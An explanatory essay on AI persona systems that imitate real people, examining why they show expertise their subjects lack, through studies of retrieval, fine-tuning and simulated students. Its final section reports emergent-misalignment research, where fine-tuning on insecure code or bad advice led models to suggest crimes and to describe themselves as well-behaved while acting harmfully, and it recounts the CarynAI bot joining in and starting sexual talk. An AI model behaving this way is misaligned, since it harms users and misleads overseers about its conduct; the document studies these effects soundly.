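# When an AI imitation of one person shows expertise that person does not have

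## Systems that imitate one person, and what counts as off-profile behaviour

A persona system is an AI system that answers as one particular real person. Its builders take a general language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and add material such as that person's messages, interviews, published writing and survey answers. Companies and researchers also call the result a digital twin, a clone or a double. Chief executives use these systems to talk to staff they have no time to meet, social scientists use them in place of survey respondents, and some people want to leave one to their great-grandchildren. But the underlying model learned from the writing of a vast number of people, and nothing in this process guarantees that the finished system will show only the knowledge its subject has.

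In an invented example, a family commissions a persona system to imitate a retired relative who taught piano and ran a school choir for thirty-five years. The system is built from ten years of her messages and a long recorded interview. Her nephew asks it how much taxable gain he has made on a house in the United States that his godfather left him. The godfather paid $80,000 for the house, it was worth $300,000 on the day he died, and the nephew has just sold it for $310,000. The system replies in her voice, with her usual joke about counting bars of rest, that the gain is about $10,000 before selling costs, because US tax law generally resets the cost of an inherited house to its market value at the date of death. The answer is correct, but the teacher, who had an accountant do her taxes every year, has never heard of the rule.

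This may be a fault even though the nephew's answer is correct, because it gives him false evidence that his aunt understands capital gains. He will probably trust the next answer more as a result, even if it is wrong. Whoever maintains the system has to work out where the skill came from, which the nephew can't tell from what he sees on his screen. The underlying model may have been able to do this sum before it was given any of her messages, in which case the persona system shows an inherited skill. Or training on her messages may have altered its behaviour on subjects she never wrote about, which would be an induced change.

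### How the underlying model learns

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, it receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, so a probability of 0.5 produces a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 produces one of about 4.6. Developers repeat this process over trillions of words.

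A language model learns about tax from its general training text, not from a separate tax module. That text includes tax guides, court opinions and forum arguments about inherited houses, and a model has to get the sum roughly right to predict the last line of a worked example well. In a second stage, developers train the model on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. This stage produces the default assistant persona, the helpful and knowledgeable character that a chat model takes on when it has no other instruction.

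### Three ways to make it answer as someone

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) lists three main techniques for making a model answer as a particular person: prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning.

Prompting means placing text before the conversation, such as a description of the teacher or the transcript of her interview. The model computes its answer from that text and the question together. Wellyanto and colleagues describe one well-known research group that supplied two hours of interview transcript per person, and another that supplied the raw text of a 500-question survey. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting the prompt restores the general model.

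Retrieval is used when an archive is too large for a prompt. Software cuts the archive into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts each question the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists, and pastes them into the prompt. Again the weights do not change, but the stored passages need checking, because a message archive also contains other people's words. In the archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used, the person they were imitating had sent only 38.9% of the messages. If the music teacher's brother once explained the inheritance rule to her by text, the system might find his explanation and present it to the nephew as hers.

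Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on a much smaller set of examples, in which the person's own words are the right answers. For example, *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on transcripts of an individual's conversation, with added markers for the timing and rhythm of speech.

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory and computation, so many builders use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Suppose one of the model's weight matrices, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with W + BA (in practice BA also carries a constant scaling factor). B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, roughly 0.4% of what W holds,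 and the builder can remove them to recover the original model. Even a change this small can affect subjects outside the training data, because BA has the same dimensions as W and acts on whatever passes through that part of the model, whether the subject is Schubert or capital gains. It may make no difference to the tax answer, but finding out requires measurement.

The techniques also differ in what they imitate well. Using more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages, Guo (2026) found in *Individual Turing Test* that fine-tuning better reproduced the volunteer's style in daily chat, while retrieval and related memory methods did better on personal opinions and preferences. Some systems combine these approaches, as *IMPersona* (2025) does with fine-tuning and a memory-inspired retrieval system.

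The possible explanations for the tax answer depend on how the family's supplier built the system. If the supplier used only prompting and retrieval, the weights that produced the answer are identical to those of the underlying model, so training on the teacher's messages cannot have created the skill. Either the model already had the skill, or the rule was somewhere in the text that the system received. If the supplier fine-tuned the model, that training could also have created the skill, but the other two explanations remain possible.

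### Doubles at work in 2026

Press accounts nearly always say that executives' doubles were "trained", a word that covers all three techniques. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, used Claude to make his double from podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). He first used it to draft text, then opened it to more than 1,000 employees under the name "Jeremy Allaire skill". Among developers, a "skill" is usually a folder of written instructions and files that a model loads when it needs them. If Allaire means the word in that sense, his double uses prompting, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone altered Claude's weights.

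At a gaming media company in Shandong, China, staff exchanged messages with an AI double of a colleague who had resigned. With his consent, the double answered routine questions, organised spreadsheets and prepared slides. China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* traces the technology to colleague.skill, an open-source project that appeared in March 2026. The article describes the model as "trained" on the former employee's working habits and conversations, which again does not specify the technique.

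"Digital Richard", the AI double of Richard Skellett at the technology consultancy Bloor Research, comes closer to a system with weights of its own. Antena 3, a Romanian news channel relaying a BBC report, describes it as a small language model that used ChatGPT to process Skellett's meetings, calls, documents and presentations. Skellett then refined it to follow his way of solving problems, which may have meant fine-tuning or a long series of edits to its instructions. Bloor has since made doubles for its team of about 50, and one analyst nearing retirement has handed part of his workload to his double.

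The company's sales deck, Bloor Research's *Digital Me* (2026), contrasts a ChatGPT "trained on everyone's data" with a product "trained on YOUR data". This is hard to believe as a description of where the product's abilities come from. Adam Dorrell, another chief executive in the Straits Times article, gave his double about two million words of his own material, which is a lot for one person but roughly a millionth of what a general model learns from. Current methods can't produce fluent English from only two million words, let alone business judgement. Any double that converses well is built on a general model and has its general knowledge.

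Buyers do not seem to mind if an AI double knows more than the person it imitates. They are assured that it will know as much as the person (Digital Richard, according to Antena 3, knows everything the real Skellett knows), but hardly anyone promises that it will know no more. Sometimes the extra knowledge is deliberate. The Straits Times reports that Harvard Business School's online boot camp lets students consult AI versions of its professors, which draw on each professor's expertise plus a body of the school's research and frameworks. In IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader*, Mark Thomas, an IT governance consultant with a double of his own, says it can run millions of scenarios at once where he could run one. A student who wants help with a start-up may welcome this, but a correct answer from such a system is poor evidence of what the professor or the consultant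 knows.

Meta's planned AI double of Mark Zuckerberg was still at an early stage in April 2026. The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026) lists his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking on strategy as the material for the double, but does not describe the technique.

### How closely they can sound like the person

Wellyanto and colleagues tested a persona system on people who knew its subject well. Their Personal Imitation Game adapts Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with hidden players. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players, a target whom the interrogator knows and an impersonator who tries to pass as the target, and then picks the real one. When people played all three roles, in ten groups of three acquaintances, interrogators picked correctly in 17 of 30 rounds,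 which is close to chance.

The researchers then built a system to imitate their lead author. It ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and used prompting and retrieval, with no fine-tuning. The archive held 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024. For each reply, the system retrieved the 50 passages closest to the current chat and combined them with a 2,400-word autobiography, a personality profile and a description of the author's writing habits. Each prompt contained roughly 31,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), of which about 25,000 were old messages.

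Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues took part, and nobody told them until the debriefing that one player was a machine. When the system competed against a human friend who was also imitating the author, interrogators chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the author, they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds.

Neither result is distinguishable from chance. If interrogators guessed at random, a split at least as lopsided as 7 to 3 would occur about a third of the time (p = 0.34), and one at least as lopsided as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). Twenty rounds are also too few to show that the author's friends could not tell him from the machine. The 95% interval for how often they would pick the author runs from 43% to 82%, so the data are consistent with an excellent imitation and with one that friends catch four times in five. The study has only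 one target, and all twenty participants were men. The more informative finding may be that 14 of the 20 reported no suspicion when asked, before the debriefing, whether any player might have been an AI. Those who did catch the system often mentioned excess, such as too many emojis, the same greeting three times, or a favourite phrase too early in the conversation.

With a prompt and an archive, a system can imitate how someone writes quite closely, but the study hardly tested whether it could imitate what the person knows. The researchers chose topics general enough to favour nobody (getting a baby elephant off a skyscraper, stopping a runaway train, dealing with a bomb in a museum). In the all-human games, they also warned players that off-topic personal questions, such as the nephew's question about tax, could lose them the round's prize. Knowledge does help friends recognise each other,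 and one participant in the human rounds mentioned how much somebody knew about football, but most groups relied on word choice, typing habits and a couple of personality traits.

The researchers anticipated the problem, and their prompt includes the instruction "you are not knowledgeable about everything". But in one chat the system brought up, without being asked, the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple now in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. The friend chatting with it had to look the temple up, and remarked that he did not know whether the author had ever been to New York.

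### What counts as off-profile competence

We cannot tell whether the system's temple remark showed knowledge that the author lacks. He had lived in the United States for twelve years and may know the museum well. To settle it, somebody would have needed to write a profile beforehand, a written account of what he knows, by subject and level.

Off-profile competence is correct, skilled performance by a persona system on a subject where, according to the profile, the person lacks the skill. Somebody competent must check that the answer is correct, and a lucky yes to a yes-or-no question does not show skill. If the profile doesn't settle whether the person has the skill, as with the temple, the right verdict is "undecided", and the remedy is to ask the person. The level of skill matters because people often know a little about subjects outside their expertise. The music teacher knows that people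 sometimes owe tax on a house sale, so a persona system may know that as well, but applying the date-of-death rule to the nephew's figures takes skill the teacher lacks. Another example is Lennybot, the double of Lenny Rachitsky, who writes and podcasts about product management. When the Straits Times reporter asked it how to launch a peanut brittle company for children, it argued that her real customers were the parents. Presumably Rachitsky could have said the same. A recipe for the brittle, with the right temperature for the sugar, would be harder to classify.

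The definition assumes that a good imitation shares the person's limits. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of how well language models mimic individual survey respondents, says a useful twin should reproduce a person's specific knowledge, opinions and "characteristic gaps". By that standard, the correct tax answer is an error of imitation, however useful the nephew finds it. Researchers who study simulated people call this kind of error competence leakage.

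Three other failures are easy to confuse with off-profile competence. One is false expertise, which is an expert's manner, or a claim to credentials, without correct content. The system would show it if it confidently cited the tax code and told the nephew that he owes tax on the full $230,000 difference between the godfather's purchase price and the sale price. This answer is more dangerous for the nephew than the correct one, because he might act on it, and it is no evidence of tax skill. He may find it hard to tell the two apart, since the tone is the same and he would need to know the law to spot the error. An answer can also mix the two failures. If the system gives the correct $10,000 and adds that it learned this in its years as a tax attorney, the figure shows off-profile competence, but the claimed career is a falsehood about the teacher's life.

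An imitation that invents an event in the person's life has, by that alone, made only an ordinary factual error about them. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next*, a chatbot interviews a journalist for nearly two hours, and he then meets the agent that researchers made from his answers. When he asks it for an embarrassing moment from its past, it invents a story about a college party where he lost his balance while dancing and fell onto a table full of snacks. The agent also guessed correctly that his family had dogs when he was a child, which he had not told it. Neither the story nor the guess took any skill that the journalist lacks.

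The last of the three is a change of character, in which the system's values, temper or conduct depart from the person's. CarynAI is a documented example. Caryn Marjorie, a social media influencer, released the chatbot in May 2023 through a company called Forever Voices. Fans paid US$1 a minute to talk to it and spent US$70,000 in the first week. Marjorie expected it to treat fans much as she would. According to The Conversation, however, users grew sexually aggressive and the bot went along with them, and it also started sexual conversations unprompted. Marjorie said that many of the chat logs were too frightening to talk about. A second company, BanterAI, then ran a version meant to be friendlier and less romantic, but it also played along with what Marjorie called dark fantasies, and she shut it down in early 2024.

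Marjorie complained about how the bot behaved, and the article does not discuss what it knew. A maintainer who tests only a system's knowledge may miss this kind of failure. The case also does not show that fine-tuning was to blame, because the published account does not cover how either company built its version. The underlying model, the instructions, pressure from users and the training data are all possible causes.

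### What is and is not documented

Accounts of real persona systems describe invented biography and out-of-character behaviour, and researchers have measured excess knowledge in simulated people in the laboratory. No well-documented case is known in which fine-tuning a deployed system on one person's data produced an expert skill unrelated to that data. A convincing report would need a builder who discloses the technique, a profile that rules the skill out, and answers to the same questions from the underlying model before fine-tuning and from the persona system after it. The accounts of the doubles at Circle, Bloor Research and the Shandong company contain no such comparison, so the absence of unrelated skills from these accounts is weak evidence that fine-tuning does not produce them.

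Papers on fine-tuned imitations describe their techniques more openly, but they mostly test how closely the imitation resembles the person. Guo had acquaintances pick the reply the volunteer was most likely to have written. For *IMPersona*, people who knew the individual chatted for three minutes and then decided whether they had been talking to the human or an AI. The music teacher's double could do well on both tests and still show expertise the teacher lacks, such as working out the nephew's tax.

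## Where unrelated expertise usually comes from

When a persona system shows a skill that its subject lacks, the underlying model most likely already had the skill, and building the system didn't remove it. If this inheritance explanation is right, off-profile competence requires nothing unusual in training, and almost any persona system will show some when a user strays from its subject's usual topics.

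### Why her messages leave the skill in place

The teacher's archive is tiny compared with the text the underlying model learned from. If she wrote twenty ten-word messages a day for ten years, she produced 730,000 words.

A small data set can still change a model noticeably, so the size of the archive doesn't settle the matter. It matters more what the training measures. Fine-tuning on her messages lowers the average penalty

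L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | the text before wᵢ)

where w₁ to w_N are the words she wrote and p is the probability that the model gives to each of them. Every term in the sum comes from some point in her messages, such as how probable the model made "Thursday" after "rehearsal has moved to". She never wrote about capital gains, so no term depends on what the model would do with a question about them.

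Two models could give the same probabilities everywhere in her archive even if only one of them can do the tax sum. Both would have the same L, so nothing in the training favours the one that can't. Training also starts from the underlying model, which can do the sum, and changes the weights only to lower L, so the finished system will usually still be able to do it. Training on one subject can sometimes change behaviour on another (persona generalisation), but the model is unlikely to lose its abilities in exactly the subjects that the teacher never studied.

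The penalty would discourage excess knowledge if the archive contained evidence of ignorance. Suppose the nephew had once texted his aunt a tax question and she had answered "No idea, ask Martin", meaning her accountant. Training would then lower L by making that reply more probable and helpful answers less probable. With enough exchanges like this, the model would learn to refer tax questions to Martin.

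People seldom write down what they don't know. Anyone who knows the teacher takes tax questions elsewhere, she phones Martin with her own instead of writing about her confusion, and an interviewer recording a family keepsake asks about the choir. Her ignorance of tax therefore leaves no text in the archive and adds nothing to L. Things she knows well can also be missing from the archive. She may be an excellent gardener who has never texted anyone about roses, and no training method could work out from her silence alone that she can prune a rose but can't compute a taxable gain.

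When the fine-tuning data don't cover a subject, the model still has to answer, so it takes the content from the default assistant persona and the voice from the fine-tuning. That voice applies to any subject, so the nephew gets a textbook answer with a joke about bars of rest in it. A system that uses only prompting and retrieval keeps all the model's skills, and the prompt can only affect which ones the user sees.

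### What fine-tuning on one person picks up

In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the family's case. They collected published interviews with 1,000 public figures and cut the transcripts into question-and-answer pairs. For 100 of these people, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, small by current standards. They trained a separate LoRA for each person on about 1,375 of that person's answers. Answers in the collection average 84.5 words, so that is roughly 116,000 words per person.

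The researchers held back each person's most recent interviews for testing. An LLM judge, a language model that classifies another model's answers, rated five broad personality traits as low, neutral or high, once from the person's real answers and once from the system's. The researchers then computed how closely the two profiles matched. A judge also compared each answer with a summary of facts from the held-back interviews and marked contradictions. The researchers also gave the systems multiple-choice tests on facts from those interviews.

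| Qwen3-8B with | Personality similarity | Answers contradicting known facts | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the person's name in the prompt | 74.8% | 14.7% | 74.4% |
| 100 of the person's answers in the prompt | 74.8% | 13.8% | 75.4% |
| one LoRA per person | 77.8% | 16.6% | 79.0% |
| one adapter trained on all 1,000 people | 61.4% | 18.2% | 76.3% |

Training a LoRA for each person, instead of putting real answers in the prompt, raised personality similarity from 74.8% to 77.8% but also raised contradictions from 13.8% to 16.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning captures how a person communicates but not what the person knows. The fine-tuned systems contradicted the record more often than even the unmodified model did when given only a name.

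The results are a little more mixed than the conclusion suggests. One step on one trait is worth ten points of personality similarity, so a three-point gain is equivalent to a single trait moving one step for about three people in ten. The multiple-choice results point the other way, since the individual LoRAs scored best. They seem to have learned enough facts about their subjects to recognise the right option, while making more mistakes when they had to write their own answers. Li and colleagues blame the limited capacity of an 8-billion-weight model. They did not fine-tune a larger one, so it is uncertain how far the result holds for the models behind commercial doubles.

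Contradictions are also different from unrelated expertise. The judge's instructions were to label an answer "neutral" if the fact summary didn't cover its subject. If a film actor's LoRA had correctly explained capital gains tax, the judge would normally have labeled the answer neutral, and it would not have counted among the 16.6%. So the experiment doesn't measure how much unrelated expertise the fine-tuned systems showed. It does show that 1,375 examples can establish little of a person's knowledge in a model. If training on someone's answers has trouble putting that person's own facts into a model, it seems unlikely to remove a skill that the answers never mention.

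### What fills the gaps

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how far personal data pull a model away from its default answers. The researchers ran 19 studies with 1,784 people who had earlier answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They built a twin of each person by placing all those answers, about 128,000 characters, in the prompt of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The people and their twins then answered the same new questions, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury sweaters, which gave 164 outcomes to compare.

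Across people, the answers of twins and originals correlated at 0.197 on average, about as strongly as height correlates with intelligence. The twins' answers therefore predicted who would score higher than whom slightly better than chance. The twins scored 0.748 on closeness to the individual's actual answer, where 1 is a perfect match and random answers scored 0.629. GPT-4.1 with no personal information scored 0.734, so adding five hundred answers per person improved the score by 0.014.

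Peng and colleagues describe the underlying model as a prior, a starting guess that the personal data should correct, and they find that the correction is too weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were 0.175 away from those of the model with no personal information and 0.252 away from those of the people they imitated. This comparison makes the twins look somewhat worse than they are, because people don't give the same answers twice, and so even a perfect twin would differ from its original. An earlier study with the same panel reported figures that imply a distance of about 0.18 between people's first and second answers to a different set of questions. This doesn't affect the gain of 0.014, since both scores come from comparisons with the same people.

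The twins also showed knowledge that their subjects lacked. In one study, 400 people answered questions about surcharges such as hotel resort fees, and their twins were far more accurate about what the fees were for. In the studies whose questions had objectively correct answers, the twins tended towards perfect accuracy. This happened even though each prompt included the person's answers to 85 questions testing cognitive ability, which gave the model much more direct evidence of the person's level than the music teacher's messages do.

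Some of the twins' excess knowledge seemed to come from well-known psychology research. Psychologists have long reported a default effect, in which people tend to stay with whichever option is already selected for them, and a famous demonstration concerns organ donation. When Peng and colleagues tried the organ donation question, the people showed no default effect and the twins showed a strong one. With a newer question about green energy, the people showed the effect and the twins did not. The researchers suspect that the twins' answers came from published accounts of the classic experiment in GPT-4.1's training text. The people themselves had probably never read those accounts.

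These twins ran mainly on prompting, so only part of this applies to a fine-tuned system. Peng and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's data, but the highest correlation of any version, 0.232, came from ordinary GPT-4.1 with the randomness of its answers set to zero. Fine-tuning on a whole panel is different from fine-tuning on one person, though, and the distances of 0.175 and 0.252 are weak evidence about a double like the teacher's. The source of the excess knowledge is the same in both kinds of system, because a fine-tuned system starts from the same kind of underlying model and a person's ordinary messages contain little that would suppress what the model can do.

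Peng and colleagues suggest that such twins may be more promising as well-informed advisors than as copies of people, but an advisor is of little use to a family that wanted an imitation of their aunt.

### When the model has instructions not to know

When the data doesn't show what a person doesn't know, a builder might tell the model directly. Education researchers have tried this most often, because trainee teachers need simulated pupils who make a child's mistakes. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a "competence paradox", in which the builder asks a broadly capable model to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. They argue that a model can't "unknow" a solution method it has learned, so its expertise still shapes its answers when it plays a novice. Its mistakes may then look like an expert's slips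 rather than the consistent errors of someone who really misunderstands the subject.

They propose that builders publish what they call an epistemic state specification, covering what the simulated learner knows and can use, what misconceptions lie behind its errors, and whether any of this changes during a conversation. Systems without a specification are labeled E0, for "unspecified". The music teacher's double is E0 and, as far as the press accounts show, so are most of the executives' doubles.

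Telling a model to act like a novice does not seem to be enough to make it respond like one. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used recordings of ten students talking through chemistry problems as they solved them, 630 remarks in all. They asked GPT-4.1 to play a novice and produce the next remark. Where a student had said only "Two atoms", the model produced a step-by-step reconstruction of the whole problem and its solution. The researchers also had the model estimate the chance that the student would get the next step right. Students succeeded on about 36% of steps, while GPT-4.1's estimates averaged 69%. The average estimate rose to 83% when the prompt also included the text of the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

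More context thus made the overestimate worse, which is a problem for suppliers who promise a more accurate imitation in exchange for more documents. But the experiment was deliberately simple. The prompts didn't describe what a novice in chemistry gets wrong, and ten students in one subject are a narrow sample. Borchers and colleagues attribute the results to training text in which experts write out solutions without hesitation or false starts. This is plausible and fits the inheritance explanation, but they did not test it by changing the training text.

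Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, examined simulators with far more explicit instructions. One simulated pupil, Raphael, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so he gets 351 for 325 − 74. According to his profile, he doesn't understand borrowing and won't learn it during the conversation. But when a teacher asked how many apples would be left after taking 30 from 325, the simulator gave the correct answer, 295, instead of the 315 that Raphael's method produces.

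The researchers studied 3,339 utterances by simulated pupils in 130 conversations with human teachers, covering addition, subtraction and a science task. They divided competence leakage into knowledge leakage, such as the correct 295, and metacognition leakage, in which the pupil recognises a misconception or learns something that, according to his profile, he doesn't. Raphael's simulator showed metacognition leakage when it told a teacher that its mistake was subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one each time.

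| Task | Violations of the profile | Knowledge leakage | Metacognition leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, grade 1 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Subtraction, grade 3 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Science, grade 5 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

The percentages are shares of the violations in each task. They don't measure how often simulators leak, because Xu and colleagues chose only conversations in which a human annotator had already found at least one violation. Too much competence also isn't the main fault in every task. In the addition task, the two kinds of leakage make up at most 44% of violations, so more than half were something else, such as a pupil failing at something the profile says he can do.

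To see when leaks come back, the researchers took cases from the subtraction and science tasks, both originally run on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat, and repeated the teacher's last remark under different conditions. Given only the profile and that remark, GPT-5.3-chat violated the profile in 61.7% of subtraction trials. The rate was 90.0% with the earlier conversation pasted into its instructions, 88.3% with the conversation replayed turn by turn, and 70.0% when the model generated the pupil's side of the conversation afresh. Rates in the science task were lower but also rose with a conversation, from 21.6% to between 33.3% and 47.1%.

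Xu and colleagues suggest that in a long conversation, the instruction to keep a misconception conflicts with the pressure to respond to the teacher. Another possibility is that the replayed conversations already contained small leaks and the model continued the pattern. That would explain why recurrence was lower when the model started the pupil's side from scratch. The samples are probably small (61.7% is 37 out of 60, which would be 20 cases run three times each), so the gap between 61.7% and 70.0% could easily be noise. The jump to around 90% is harder to dismiss. A family that tests a double with one tax question may see less leakage than the nephew will after chatting with it for half an hour.

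The more capable models in the study leaked less on the whole. They should have leaked more if leakage simply reflected how much a model can do, as a crude version of the inheritance explanation implies. Leakage probably also depends on how well a model follows instructions, and the more capable models may keep to a written profile more faithfully. The comparison is flawed because all the cases were GPT-5.3-chat's own failures, and a stronger model such as GPT-5.5 may fail in cases that nobody tested. The finding is still encouraging for builders who write a profile, but less so for those who don't, because a double without a profile has no limits to follow and a better underlying model may just give it more skills.

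More reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model work through a problem at greater length before it answers, did not consistently help. At high effort, GPT-5.5 violated the profile slightly less often on single questions than it did with no reasoning, but more often in conversations. The model may use the extra reasoning to check its answer against the profile, but it may equally use it to solve the subtraction.

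These pupils are fictional children created with prompts, so the evidence from them applies to imitations of real people only by analogy. Those imitations probably do worse at leaving out expertise the person lacks, since the model playing Raphael still gave the right answer when it should have been wrong, even though his designers had written down exactly what he can't do.

### Other people's expertise in the archive

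The teacher's archive can also contain someone else's expertise. Suppose a friend of hers, a property lawyer, sent her forty careful emails over two years about a dispute over the lease on the choir's rehearsal hall, explaining notice periods and break clauses. When a great-niece asks the double how to get out of a lease on a flat, it may answer from the lawyer's emails in the teacher's voice.

How much those emails matter depends on the technique. In fine-tuning, forty emails among 73,000 messages contribute little to the average penalty. Retrieval picks the passages closest to the question, so when someone asks about leases, the system will use the lawyer's emails nearly every time, however rare they are in the archive.

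A fine-tuned system may still learn to write the lawyer's sentences, depending on which words count towards L. If the supplier counts only the teacher's words and uses everyone else's as context, the model learns how she replies to a lawyer. If the supplier exports whole email threads as plain text and trains on all of it, the model also learns to write what the lawyer wrote. Even with the first method, email is difficult to separate by author because a reply often includes the earlier message underneath. And if the lawyer drafted a letter to the landlord and the teacher sent it under her own name, every record of who sent what will show it as hers.

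Identifying who said what is laborious even in material cleaner than a private archive like the teacher's. For the interview collection, which was mostly two-person conversations recorded for the public, Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to reject group discussions and material that did not come from the person being interviewed, and to label the speaker of every turn. Trained annotators then reviewed about 32,000 records and kept 73.5% of them.

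Expertise from the archive often includes details that identify its source. If the double tells the great-niece that she must give notice by Lady Day, and the old lease on the rehearsal hall had that unusual term, the answer almost certainly came from the emails. A general account of break clauses could have come from the archive, the underlying model, or both, because the model can produce general information about leases and use it to elaborate on retrieved passages. Even if the lawyer's email was among those passages, the supplier would have to remove it and ask again to find out whether the answer depended on it.

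An email in the teacher's inbox also doesn't show that she understood it. She may have learned enough from her friend to explain a break clause herself, and then a simple explanation from her double is a fair imitation. Or she may have written to a lawyer for the usual reason, that she didn't understand the matter herself. Either way, the advice was about the lease on one hall, and the great-niece will take it as her great-aunt's advice about a flat.

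## When fine-tuning changes behaviour far from its data

The penalty L does not remove the model's skill at tax or prevent its other behaviour from changing. Each update changes weights that the model uses on every subject. If a broad change in behaviour lowers the penalty on her messages as much as a narrow one would, training may well produce the broad change.

Researchers have produced broad changes like this many times since early 2025, and they usually explain them in terms of characters. A model trained on conversations in which an assistant gives bad advice about cars could learn just what to write when a user asks about cars. It could also learn that the assistant is the sort of character who gives bad advice, which would affect its answers on everything else. People who build persona systems deliberately try to teach a model a character, so they need to know what else the model learns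 along with it, and whether that can include expert skills.

### From insecure code to bank robbery

The best-known case comes from Betley, Tan and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to prompts unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study of the same effect, reports that nothing similar happened after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the conversation framed as educational. The educational version is the more informative control because it still contains insecure code, but the code comes from someone helping a student rather than someone quietly sabotaging a customer.

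OpenAI's follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the effect was specific to code. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on the different sets of answers and gave each copy 44 prompts from the original study. A grading model counted responses as misaligned if they showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the sets of correct answers did not.

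OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plainer account of the same work, gives the example of a user who needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. The original GPT-4o starts its list with freelance work, while the copy trained on bad advice about car maintenance starts with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Another experiment also supports the character explanation. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a grader scores each one, to train o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the grader rewarded wrong answers, the model again became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning it sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona", whereas the original model had often referred to its role as ChatGPT. A score carries far less information than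 a worked example, so if scores alone can produce a malicious character, the model probably had most of that character already.

The researchers then examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of components, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. From 2.1 million components, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers, then narrowed those to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest of the ten responds, in ordinary internet text, mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed them. Training on just 120 examples of secure code brought a copy misaligned by insecure code back to 0% misalignment. The original fine-tuning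 therefore looks much more like switching the model between characters it could already play than like teaching it a new one.

A replication, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), found misalignment rates between 16.67% and 35.00% across its models and subjects. Most of the internal features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to good or bad conduct. But features related to roleplay, sarcasm and manipulation grew stronger in all the models, while those related to refusals, empathetic language and the assistant's own identity grew weaker. A supplier who fine-tunes a model to talk like a retired music teacher presumably also strengthens roleplay and weakens the assistant's identity, since that is the purpose of the fine-tuning. However, the replication did not include imitations of real people.

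Some results fit the character explanation badly, since a model that had taken on a villain's character should describe itself as misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They showed each fine-tuned model a description of a well-behaved AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which it resembled. The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice picked the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice picked the well-behaved one every time. Yet when the researchers sampled ten answers per question and kept the most harmful, those three models gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions. On a broader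 self-assessment, where 1 means fully misaligned, the same three scored between 0.28 and 0.41, against 0.04 for the original model, so training had partly changed how they described themselves. A model's self-description evidently doesn't always match its conduct, so a double's assurance that it knows nothing about tax would be poor evidence that it can't do the nephew's sum.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. Models fine-tuned on harmful data chose extreme ratings more often when they answered questionnaires in character, and their answers to the same question in the same role varied more between attempts. On this account, some of the broad change in behaviour comes from the model playing every character less well, including the one the prompt asks for. A family's messages are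 more like the study's harmless control data than its harmful data, so the finding may not apply to a double.

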